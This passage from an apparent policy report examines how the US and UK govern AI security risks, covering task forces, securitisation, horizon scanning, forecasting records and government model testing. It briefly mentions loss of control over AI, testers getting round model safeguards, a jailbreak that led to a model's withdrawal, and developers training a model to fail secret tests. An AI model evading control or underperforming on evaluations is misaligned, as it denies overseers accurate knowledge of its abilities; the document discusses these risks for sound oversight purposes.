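The Super Intelligence Force has a wider remit. Gold reported that the force's risk report, commissioned from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, covers three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The third area lets the advisers consider both loss of control and whether companies admit it when something goes wrong.

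The Force's committees do not cover every subject in the report. According to Reuters, they cover reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. The report includes biosecurity, but no committee is clearly responsible for acting on those findings. The Force sent workforce and economic effects to the Department of Labor. Clayton said the Force would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). This part of its remit may make it hard for the Force to report that a risk needs a new law.

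Britain explicitly names loss of control as an AI risk. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from loss of control and other AI risks. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses and respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

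The British approach is to deal with the problem through a law on protecting services such as hospitals and utilities. This helps a hospital that a runaway agent might break into, but does much less about the laboratory that built the agent. Narayan asked laboratories not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks.

Some American officials share the British concern. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department. These figures are opinions and should not be used to plan budgets, but they are enough to answer the question about scale.

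### The dispute over securitisation

Scholars call it *securitisation* when an issue leaves ordinary politics and people start to handle it as a security problem. In the classic account, someone justifies urgent and exceptional measures by persuading an audience that a threat, real or not, endangers the survival of something they value. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, uses the word more loosely, for a spectrum from the Manhattan Project to the internet. On this view, AI becomes more securitised whenever decisions about it move from civilian and commercial circles to security officials.

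Supporters of such a move point first to security officials' authority, which can get a company's attention, as the suspension of Anthropic's model shows. Security officials can also keep information secret when publishing it would be dangerous, such as a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen. And they can act quickly. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of its tasks, while the proposals in Congress for compulsory testing listed by the Congressional Research Service were still a bill and a draft.

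Such orders can be rescinded as quickly as a task force can be disbanded. The same researchers noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, tells security agencies to speed up their use of AI. NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses and required extra checks on others, to protect people's rights. NSPM-11 has no equivalent, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC. The administration can reply that NSPM-11 still requires AI systems to operate within the law, but EPIC objects that agencies get little guidance on how to do that. This is a fair complaint, since an official buying software needs a procedure for applying the law.

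Secrecy also reduces public debate. If a government keeps the threshold for a "covered" model secret, outsiders cannot argue that it is too high. It can reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of harm it tests for, who decides and what happens after a bad result, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

The most consequential criticism concerns rivalry between states. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments and companies use fear of a foreign lead to justify removing safety rules, which makes every country less safe. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops safeguards to move faster loses lasting protection for a brief advantage. Even a few months' lead may help if defenders use it to fix their software, which is a reason to give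 them early access to new models but doesn't justify skipping safety tests.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) offers some evidence on how word choice matters. It coded 25 American statements and documents from government, technical organisations and the press. Passages about regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, which explains only part of the difference. The sample is small, and what people say may differ from what they do. Still, the pattern supports the paper's argument that talk of adversaries invites exceptional measures, while talk of risk leads towards ordinary, lasting rules.

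Security language doesn't always weaken regulation, however. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, argues that concern about security produces comprehensive state regulation in China, because officials see AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development. In the United States, without security oversight there may realistically be very little oversight at all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes an administration that governs AI through cybersecurity, procurement and similar tools instead of a regulatory regime. Someone who wants frontier models tested there might therefore accept the security label despite its drawbacks.

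A remit can avoid some of the bias towards rivalry if it names dangers rather than countries. "Theft or misuse of a frontier model" covers a Chinese spy, an American criminal and a careless employee. A remit for "Chinese AI" would miss some of that danger and include much that is harmless.

### The renaming of the British institute

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the Institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

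When Rishi Sunak set up the Institute as prime minister in 2023, he had promised that it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed, and pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

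Kyle first replied that the Institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the renaming broke a promise more than it changed the Institute's work, but that still matters to people who had relied on the promise. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) gave Parliament a better answer, saying that the technology department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Challenge supported the development of ways to reduce bias, which is useful but does not make an employer stop using a biased program.

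Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a different concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it renamed the AI Safety Institute. It argues that the Institute cannot test companies' models without their cooperation. The Institute's blunt public letter of November 2026 suggests that it is still willing to speak out, although a general warning is easier to give than an unfavourable assessment of a partner's product.

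The Institute kept loss of control in its remit after the name change. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the original institute had aimed to tackle it. The announcement of the new name left it off the list of examples, but Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves, and by late 2026 the subject was central to the Institute's advice to Burnham. The critics were right that the Institute would drop bias as a concern under the security label, but it still covered risks that did not come from human enemies.

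Judged by the five questions, Kyle was right to take bias away from a security body. The weakness was that his assurance depended on programmes inside a ministry that Burnham's government abolished seventeen months later. When a committee declines to take on a risk, it should record which office is now responsible for it and check that the office still exists.

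## Horizon scanning: finding threats before they are urgent

Officials use horizon scanning to find risks that nobody has proposed yet, which a committee can then judge using the five questions above. They search systematically for *weak signals*, which are early, ambiguous evidence that a change may be coming. A weak signal might be a blog post about an AI agent that worked for three days without getting stuck, or a sudden halving in the price of a hacking tool on a criminal forum. Most weak signals come to nothing, so much of the work is filtering those out while keeping the few that matter.

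The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, publishes a free manual that covers horizon scanning, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). It distinguishes futures work, which allows for the system behind past trends to change, from forecasting models, which extend those trends and assume the system will keep working in the same way. A committee on AI needs both, because forecasts help it judge when a capability it already worries about will arrive, and scanning can reveal one it had never considered.

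### A scanning round

Officials first write a *scoping question*, which sets the scan's subject and time period. In the Government Office for Science's example, a project on the future of the car would miss changes that a project on the future of mobility would catch. Similarly, a scan of "the future of chatbots" would have missed AI agents. A better question for a security committee would be "What developments in AI could help someone shut down an essential service, or lead an AI system to do so, in the next two years?"

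The Toolkit recommends looking 10, 20 or more years ahead. That suits flood defences, but few people can say anything useful about AI 20 years from now. A committee could run one scan that looks six to 24 months ahead and a smaller one that looks 10 years ahead, for problems that develop slowly, such as dependence on foreign chips.

Next, a group of scanners collects signals. The manual suggests starting with no more than ten people from varied backgrounds. They read other organisations' scans, trade journals, foreign newspapers and researchers' social media posts, including material in other languages. Each scanner writes one page a week on a single development, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question and why it might matter, so ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks. Scanners should include ideas that seem irrelevant at first.

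The organisers then sort the pages, often using PESTLE, a scheme with six categories: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. Counting the pages in each category shows whether the scanners have read too narrowly. In an AI scan, most pages will tend to be about technology, although a change in what insurers will cover may reveal more about cyberattacks than another set of test scores.

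Clustering comes next, and it often produces the best ideas. Suppose one page describes the agent that worked for three days, another reports that water companies cannot find enough control-room staff, and a third mentions a company that lets software adjust its pumps overnight. The pages belong in different categories, and none would have worried anyone alone, but together they suggest that water companies may soon hand control rooms to AI agents because they have nobody else to run them.

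In a workshop, the scanners and a few outsiders then judge which clusters matter. They place each one on a grid of likelihood and impact, and ask whether existing policy takes account of it. This is only a rough sorting, and the proper scoring comes later in the review. The Toolkit labels events with high impact and low likelihood "medium to low risks", though it tells scanners to report them anyway. A security committee should ignore that label, since the worst AI risks may well be events of this kind.

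A second grid helps the committee decide what to do by sorting changes according to how important they are and how certain their outcomes are. The committee should act now on important changes with fairly certain outcomes, and use scenarios to explore important changes that could go several ways. It can track less important changes with uncertain outcomes and leave the rest.

The scanners put four to eight items in a brief for the committee. Two pages are enough if each item states what has changed, how good the evidence is and what the committee needs to decide.

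Finally, the secretariat chooses indicators to watch for each item. For the water companies, the indicator could be the number that let an AI agent change pump settings without a person's approval. A named official would get the figure from the regulator every quarter and report back if it rose above five. Some indicators can later become trigger points, which oblige the committee to meet or act.

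### Choosing a method

Source scanning of this kind is one of several methods, and the right choice depends on what the committee already knows and how soon it needs an answer.

| Method | When it fits | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source scanning | Nobody yet knows what to worry about | About six weeks, or continuous | Produces more signals than anyone can study |
| Delphi survey | Experts disagree or defer to a senior colleague | Three to six months | Too slow for a model release |
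| Three horizons | Departments need to find their outdated assumptions | Half a day, plus preparation | Limited to what the participants know |
| Technology readiness levels | Equipment is moving from laboratory to use | A few days per technology | Misleading for software |
| Trend extrapolation | Several comparable measurements exist | A few hours | Trends can bend |
| Forecasting tournament | The question will have a clear answer within about two years | Weeks with people, less with AI | Covers only the questions someone asks |

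A *Delphi survey* questions experts in repeated anonymous rounds. In the version the Government Office for Science describes, 12 to 16 experts each name about ten emerging issues. The organisers merge the answers into one list and ask everyone to pick the ten most important. The most popular 40 per cent or so go to a third round, in which the experts score each issue out of ten for importance and perhaps urgency. Anonymity lets a junior analyst contradict a famous professor. The organisers should also look at the issues with low average scores, since a few experts may have seen something the others missed.

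In a *three-horizons* workshop, participants make three lists. The first covers assumptions people make today, such as that a caller who sounds like the minister is the minister. The second covers changes that are barely visible now but could become normal, such as cheap voice cloning. For the third, participants pair each assumption with the change that threatens it and work out how to adapt, perhaps by requiring officials to call back on a known number. The method works well with departments that think AI has little to do with them.

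*Technology readiness levels* are a nine-point scale that NASA developed. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle, and at level 9, the complete system has worked in real use. The scale suits technologies such as quantum computers and military drones, which take years to move through the levels. It works badly for general AI models because a company can release a model to millions of people within weeks of learning what it can do.

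*Trend extrapolation* extends a line through past measurements. Many AI measures grow by a constant factor rather than a constant amount. If a quantity starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, it reaches H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. Suppose AI systems can reliably complete tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach 12 hours in a year, but only about five hours if it doubles every seven months. The committee should see both figures, because nobody can be sure which trend will hold.

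### Screening 400 signals

Scanners who do their job well will collect too many signals. Ten people who each write one single-page signal a week would need 40 weeks to produce 400, but a larger network with software could do it in a quarter. Suppose that 10 of those 400 are real threats, and that a team reading them all quickly catches 80 per cent of the real threats and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 390. The team flags 47 signals, of which 8 are real threats and 39 are false alarms.

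About five in every six flags are false, even though the team judged each signal fairly well. Harmless signals outnumber real threats by 39 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Ministers who received all 47 flags would soon stop reading them.

A second screen changes this a great deal. Suppose another team checks the 47 flags with the same success rates as the first.

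| Stage | Signals left | Real threats | False alarms | Share that are real | Real threats lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 400 | 10 | 390 | 2.5% | 0 |
| First screen | 47 | 8 | 39 | 17% | 2 |
| Second screen | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 62% | 3.6 |

The numbers are averages, so they include fractions. The committee now gets about ten items, most of them real, but the screening has removed more than a third of the real threats. A less strict second screen, which keeps 95 per cent of the real threats and 25 per cent of the false alarms, would leave about 17 items, of which 7.6 would be real. Reading seven more items to keep one more real threat is worthwhile when that threat could stop a region's water supply.

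The calculation assumes that the second team's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both teams have the same training and read the same pages, the false alarms that fooled the first team will probably fool the second too. The second team should have new evidence, such as an intelligence report or a test of the AI model in question.

The two threats that the first team missed are among 353 rejected signals. Rechecking 35 of these at random would find at least one of the two only 19 per cent of the time. Keeping all the rejected signals searchable and returning to them when a related signal arrives is better, because the importance of a signal such as the page about pumps might not be clear until months later.

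### What forecasting tournaments have shown

Once a committee has identified a threat, it will want to know when it might happen. The best evidence that people can answer such questions comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams from universities and industry recruited volunteers to estimate the probabilities of events in world politics, and IARPA scored the estimates once the outcomes were known.

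The Good Judgment Project, an academic team, won the tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. It also outperformed an intelligence community prediction market by 25 or 30 per cent, although the analysts using that market had secret information. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* puts its lead over the four other teams at 35 to 72 per cent.

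The volunteers' win over the intelligence analysts is the most famous result but also the least secure. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* acknowledges that the study compared analysts' forecasts from a prediction market with volunteers' forecasts from surveys. Part of the gap may therefore come from the method, and the result does not show that secret information is useless.

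The tournament's practical lessons are easier to trust. In a randomised trial, a one-hour course on probability and common biases improved accuracy. Analysts disliked giving numbers that someone could later score, but *ACE Forecasting*, the American government's account of the tournament, notes that anonymity made it easier for them to take that risk. A committee could adopt both practices at almost no cost.

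The researchers called the most accurate 2 per cent of the tournament's participants *superforecasters*. These people had shown their skill at predicting politics, but they have found AI progress harder to predict.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. By 2025, it could score 38 of the 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

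Forecasters underestimated progress on some technologies but greatly overestimated it on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. A committee should therefore ask for the trend line first and require anyone whose forecast departs from it to explain why.

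The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own estimates, the higher risk therefore already applied.

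Other forecasters did better. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted AI progress for the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts were close on most tests. They expected a score of 40 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best system scored 40.7. But they underestimated the score on a hacking test, expecting 62 per cent when the result was 82, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Two errors prove little, but these concerned hacking and weapons, which a security committee most needs to get right.

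Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey, the median estimate of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of the seven (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd also found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the results they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. Committees should not assume that progress will always be much slower than company heads predict, though they have good reason to distrust people with products to sell.

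The wording of a question can also hide a threat. Another panel of experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030 at about 20 per cent. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave it 40 per cent by 2030 but only 2 per cent by 2027. Under the question's rules, a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. The official answer for 2027 is therefore almost certain to be "no", even though OpenAI announced a solution in 2026. A committee that wants warning of a new capability should ask when a system will first show it rather than when an institution will confirm it.

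Forecasts further into the future deserve even less trust. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that their median date for AI to outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A good short-term record also doesn't show whom to believe about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the early questions and their views on long-term risks.

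Repeated forecasts that look six to 24 months ahead are the most useful to a committee, because it can see who was right and adjust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones within that period. It cites a 2021–2023 experiment in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The committee should ask both groups and combine their answers, since the median forecast in a 2022 tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

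### Using AI to forecast

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several were statistically level with superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024, a limitation the institute also acknowledged. Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that human professionals kept a small lead in a separate tournament that spring. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people.

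The difference in cost matters more to a committee than the remaining dispute over the ranking. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander noted, so a secretariat could afford only a few questions a year. With AI, it could put a probability on every item in its brief and update them all every Monday.

It is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Alexander lists these among the problems researchers still have to solve. They are also the questions ministers ask most, such as whether requiring DNA companies to check their customers would make an attack less likely. Security is also a problem, because a list of a government's questions reveals what it fears. Officials should therefore run sensitive questions on their own computers, not on a company's public service.

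### Singapore's scanning programme

Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) programme is one of the longest-running government scanning programmes. It dates from 2004, when a review led to a new national security framework. According to RSIS (2020), a Singapore school of international studies, Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister, said it would help the country "anticipate and deal with shocks to our system". The government put the programme in the National Security Coordination Secretariat, inside the Prime Minister's Office.

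At first RAHS was mainly software. Singapore Management University's *SMU & National Security Coordination Secretariat partner on pilot RAHS Outreach Initiative* (2007) describes a tool to help analysts pick up weak signals of worrying trends. Singapore developed it in consultation with John Poindexter, a former American National Security Adviser, according to The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)*. Poindexter had designed Total Information Awareness, a data-gathering system that the United States planned after the attacks of September 2001 but never approved. A scanning system can turn into surveillance unless its rules limit what it collects about individuals.

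By 2012, the programme had three centres. One published reports on emerging risks, another trained ministries and helped them with projects, and the third tested new methods and built them into the software. The director, Lock Pin Chew, described in an interview how courses taught 20 to 30 officials at a time to scan for themselves (Brockmann, 2013, *Integrating Foresight into Policy*). This training is probably the feature most worth copying, because a health ministry that can scan will notice things that a central team of generalists would miss.

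Chew said the hardest part was getting officials to commit to the work. Many agreed that it was important but were too busy with immediate problems. Projects went ahead when managers found them relevant. Chew acknowledged that this was a problem, because good foresight is often counter-intuitive and managers are therefore least likely to support the ideas that most need attention. Some projects had little to do with national security, including one on how people felt about housing.

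There is little evidence on whether RAHS gave earlier warning of threats. Chew pointed to sceptics who attended workshops, found the tools useful and told their colleagues. This shows that officials valued the programme, but not that its warnings were right. RSIS saw the COVID-19 pandemic as showing the limits of foresight. One surprise does not prove a programme useless, particularly since the benefits of futures work, such as a bad idea avoided, are difficult to prove afterwards, as the Government Office for Science warns. A committee that wants better evidence should record its warnings with dates and probabilities from the first round.

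The NSCS, as the secretariat is known, still lists anticipating emerging security risks among its tasks, though without naming RAHS.

### Why scans fail

Many scans produce a list that nobody acts on. The people who write the list often have no power to act on it, and ministers first see it when it is finished. The Government Office for Science recommends involving decision-makers from the start, for example by interviewing them before the scan begins. It suggests asking them what they would ask a time traveller who knew how things had turned out. A minister who has asked whether the water supply kept running will be more willing to read a short paper on threats to it. The committee should also make a decision on every item, even if that decision is to drop it, and the secretariat should record who has to act.

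Horizon scanning can also fail because it happens too rarely. In Singapore, scenario planning was part of the annual planning and budget cycle, according to Ng (2013). That helps futures work get funding. But if an AI capability doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold between annual scans.

Even a three-week survey can be too slow. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, a panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new result put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Scanners should therefore collect signals continuously, sort them monthly, and be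 able to send an urgent one to the committee's chair the same day. The budget can still follow the annual cycle.

Scans also fail when all the experts come from one circle. The 421 people who made forecasts for 2025 came mainly through one organisation's newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. They still forecast most test scores well, so a narrow group can be accurate about what it follows closely. But they expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and Epoch AI put the real figure at about 0.6 per cent. People who follow AI every day may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

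Most of a security committee's usual advisers come from intelligence, defence and a few AI companies, so they have blind spots. Reserving a third of the places on each panel for people from other fields would help. An insurer may see a new kind of fraud in its claims before any agency does, and a night-shift engineer at a water company will know whether anyone still checks how the software runs the pumps.

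## Getting evidence about AI systems from testers, intelligence agencies and companies

A horizon scan may show the committee that water companies could soon let AI agents run their control rooms. To learn what the scan won't show, the secretariat has to ask the government's testers whether those agents can run the pumps safely, its intelligence agencies whether a hostile state plans to tamper with them, and the companies that build the models what faults they already know about.

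| Source | What it can show | Where it is blind |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluations | What a particular model can do in a test, and how easily testers get round its safeguards | Models the testers cannot obtain, abilities nobody thought to test, behaviour outside the test |
| Intelligence | Who is trying to steal, build or misuse AI, and sometimes how far they have got | Groups the agencies are not watching, plans nobody has made yet, technical details the source did not understand |
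| Company disclosures | How developers trained a model, how customers use it, what has gone wrong inside the company | Anything the company has not noticed or would rather not admit |

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can stop it from doing.

The sources are most useful when they check each other. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A company has some reason to exaggerate its product's power, but Britain's AI Security Institute had early access and found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to the law firm Wiggin. Ministers could then warn the public with some confidence. In their open letter *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told businesses that AI was becoming able to do hacking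 work that had required rare expertise. Ministers still needed the intelligence agencies to find out whether a criminal gang already had a similar tool, because neither the company nor the testers could tell them.

Those agencies often have to infer how an attack was carried out after it has happened. In late November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham believed the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigators were still at work. This inference is reasonable, but a skilled human team with good software can also move fast.

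### Britain's AI Security Institute

The Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the Institute that November during a summit at Bletchley Park, and it has relied on the companies' cooperation since then.

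In a typical hacking test, evaluators build a copy of an office network, give the model some tools and ask it to reach a protected file. They run the test many times and record how far the model gets. The results depend heavily on the kind of access testers have. A tester who uses the same chat window as the public will mostly learn how well the model refuses. To find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, testers need a version that doesn't refuse, which only the developer can supply.

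A company can also stop supplying anything. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By early December the Institute had published results from a pre-release version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, so any break in access was temporary. But a committee that needed an assessment in September might have had to rely on the company's own account.

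### The American testers

The American civilian counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements did not require anyone to publish the results.

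Commerce officials know little about designing nuclear weapons, and the people who do know cannot discuss it freely. In November 2024 the centre's predecessor therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and jointly assess nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and other risks.

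The taskforce's design was sensible, and another government could copy it, but it is unclear whether the taskforce still meets. It was meant to carry out the approach in NSM-25, which has since been rescinded, and the institute that chaired the taskforce has a new name and mission.

### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 set up a separate procedure in June 2026, which covers only hacking. It works in four steps.

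1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and later to everyone else.

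Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. The Congressional Research Service said the procedure could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The federation wants research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to check the assessments. These centres already work for the Defense Department, have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. A 30-day window leaves little time for another review. I think it is still worth having the centres check at least the tests and the threshold,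 which they could do before any particular model arrives.

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House did not publish the framework either, although it is unclassified.

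*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No public evidence links the framework to the model Anthropic reportedly withheld, but British officials should know whether an American rule could cut off their testers.

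The tests themselves need to stay secret, partly because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. But there seems to be little danger in publishing a procedure the companies have already seen.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so if TRAINS has lapsed, it is also unclear who would bring the nuclear and biological laboratories into testing a new model. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have written to Jay Clayton urging a comprehensive approach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

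### The duties in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in the security agencies, requires the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the NSA, and the defence and energy secretaries to work with companies to secure data centres and advanced AI. The NSA does this through its AI Security Center. The Congressional Research Service notes that working with companies could involve sharing information, testing systems together, doing joint research or providing technical support. For example, an analyst who learns that foreign spies are targeting a model could warn its developer, and the developer might report a suspicious login that the agency had missed.

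The memorandum also tells security agencies to give their staff the most advanced commercial models, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen explains that the memorandum brings testing inside the security agencies, whereas the Biden administration had sent it through a civilian standards body. The agencies are to have their own test range, standard methods, specialist staff and computing power. Companies may not disable or substantially change a system in use without the government's approval. In the same paper, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy. His main doubt is whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

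The tests an intelligence agency runs when choosing an AI model can show whether it summarises intercepted messages accurately, but not what a terrorist could do with it. An agency that has just given a model to thousands of analysts also has an incentive not to find it dangerous. The committee should therefore ask for a separate assessment of misuse from people who did not choose the model.

A council should also ask the intelligence agencies questions that only they can answer, such as whether any foreign service has obtained a copy of an unreleased American model. Asking them how good Chinese AI is would be much less useful, since testers can download many Chinese models and find out.

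### Whether to compel companies

In both countries, testing depends on companies agreeing to it. Supporters say this is quick and gets better information, because engineers who want to help will explain an odd result, while those acting on legal advice may hand over the minimum. The James Madison Institute points out that developers can share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release without any new law. It also warns that any government choke point, however well meant, will become a tool of political power for a later administration.

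Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not have made the reviews compulsory by executive order alone, and would have needed an existing law that gave him the power or a new one from Congress.

Although the system was voluntary, the US government put a good deal of pressure on AI companies in summer 2026. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence that no law authorises.

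The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that secret rules would let a president hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June decision for resting on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The decision was apparently a response to Amazon's report of a *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

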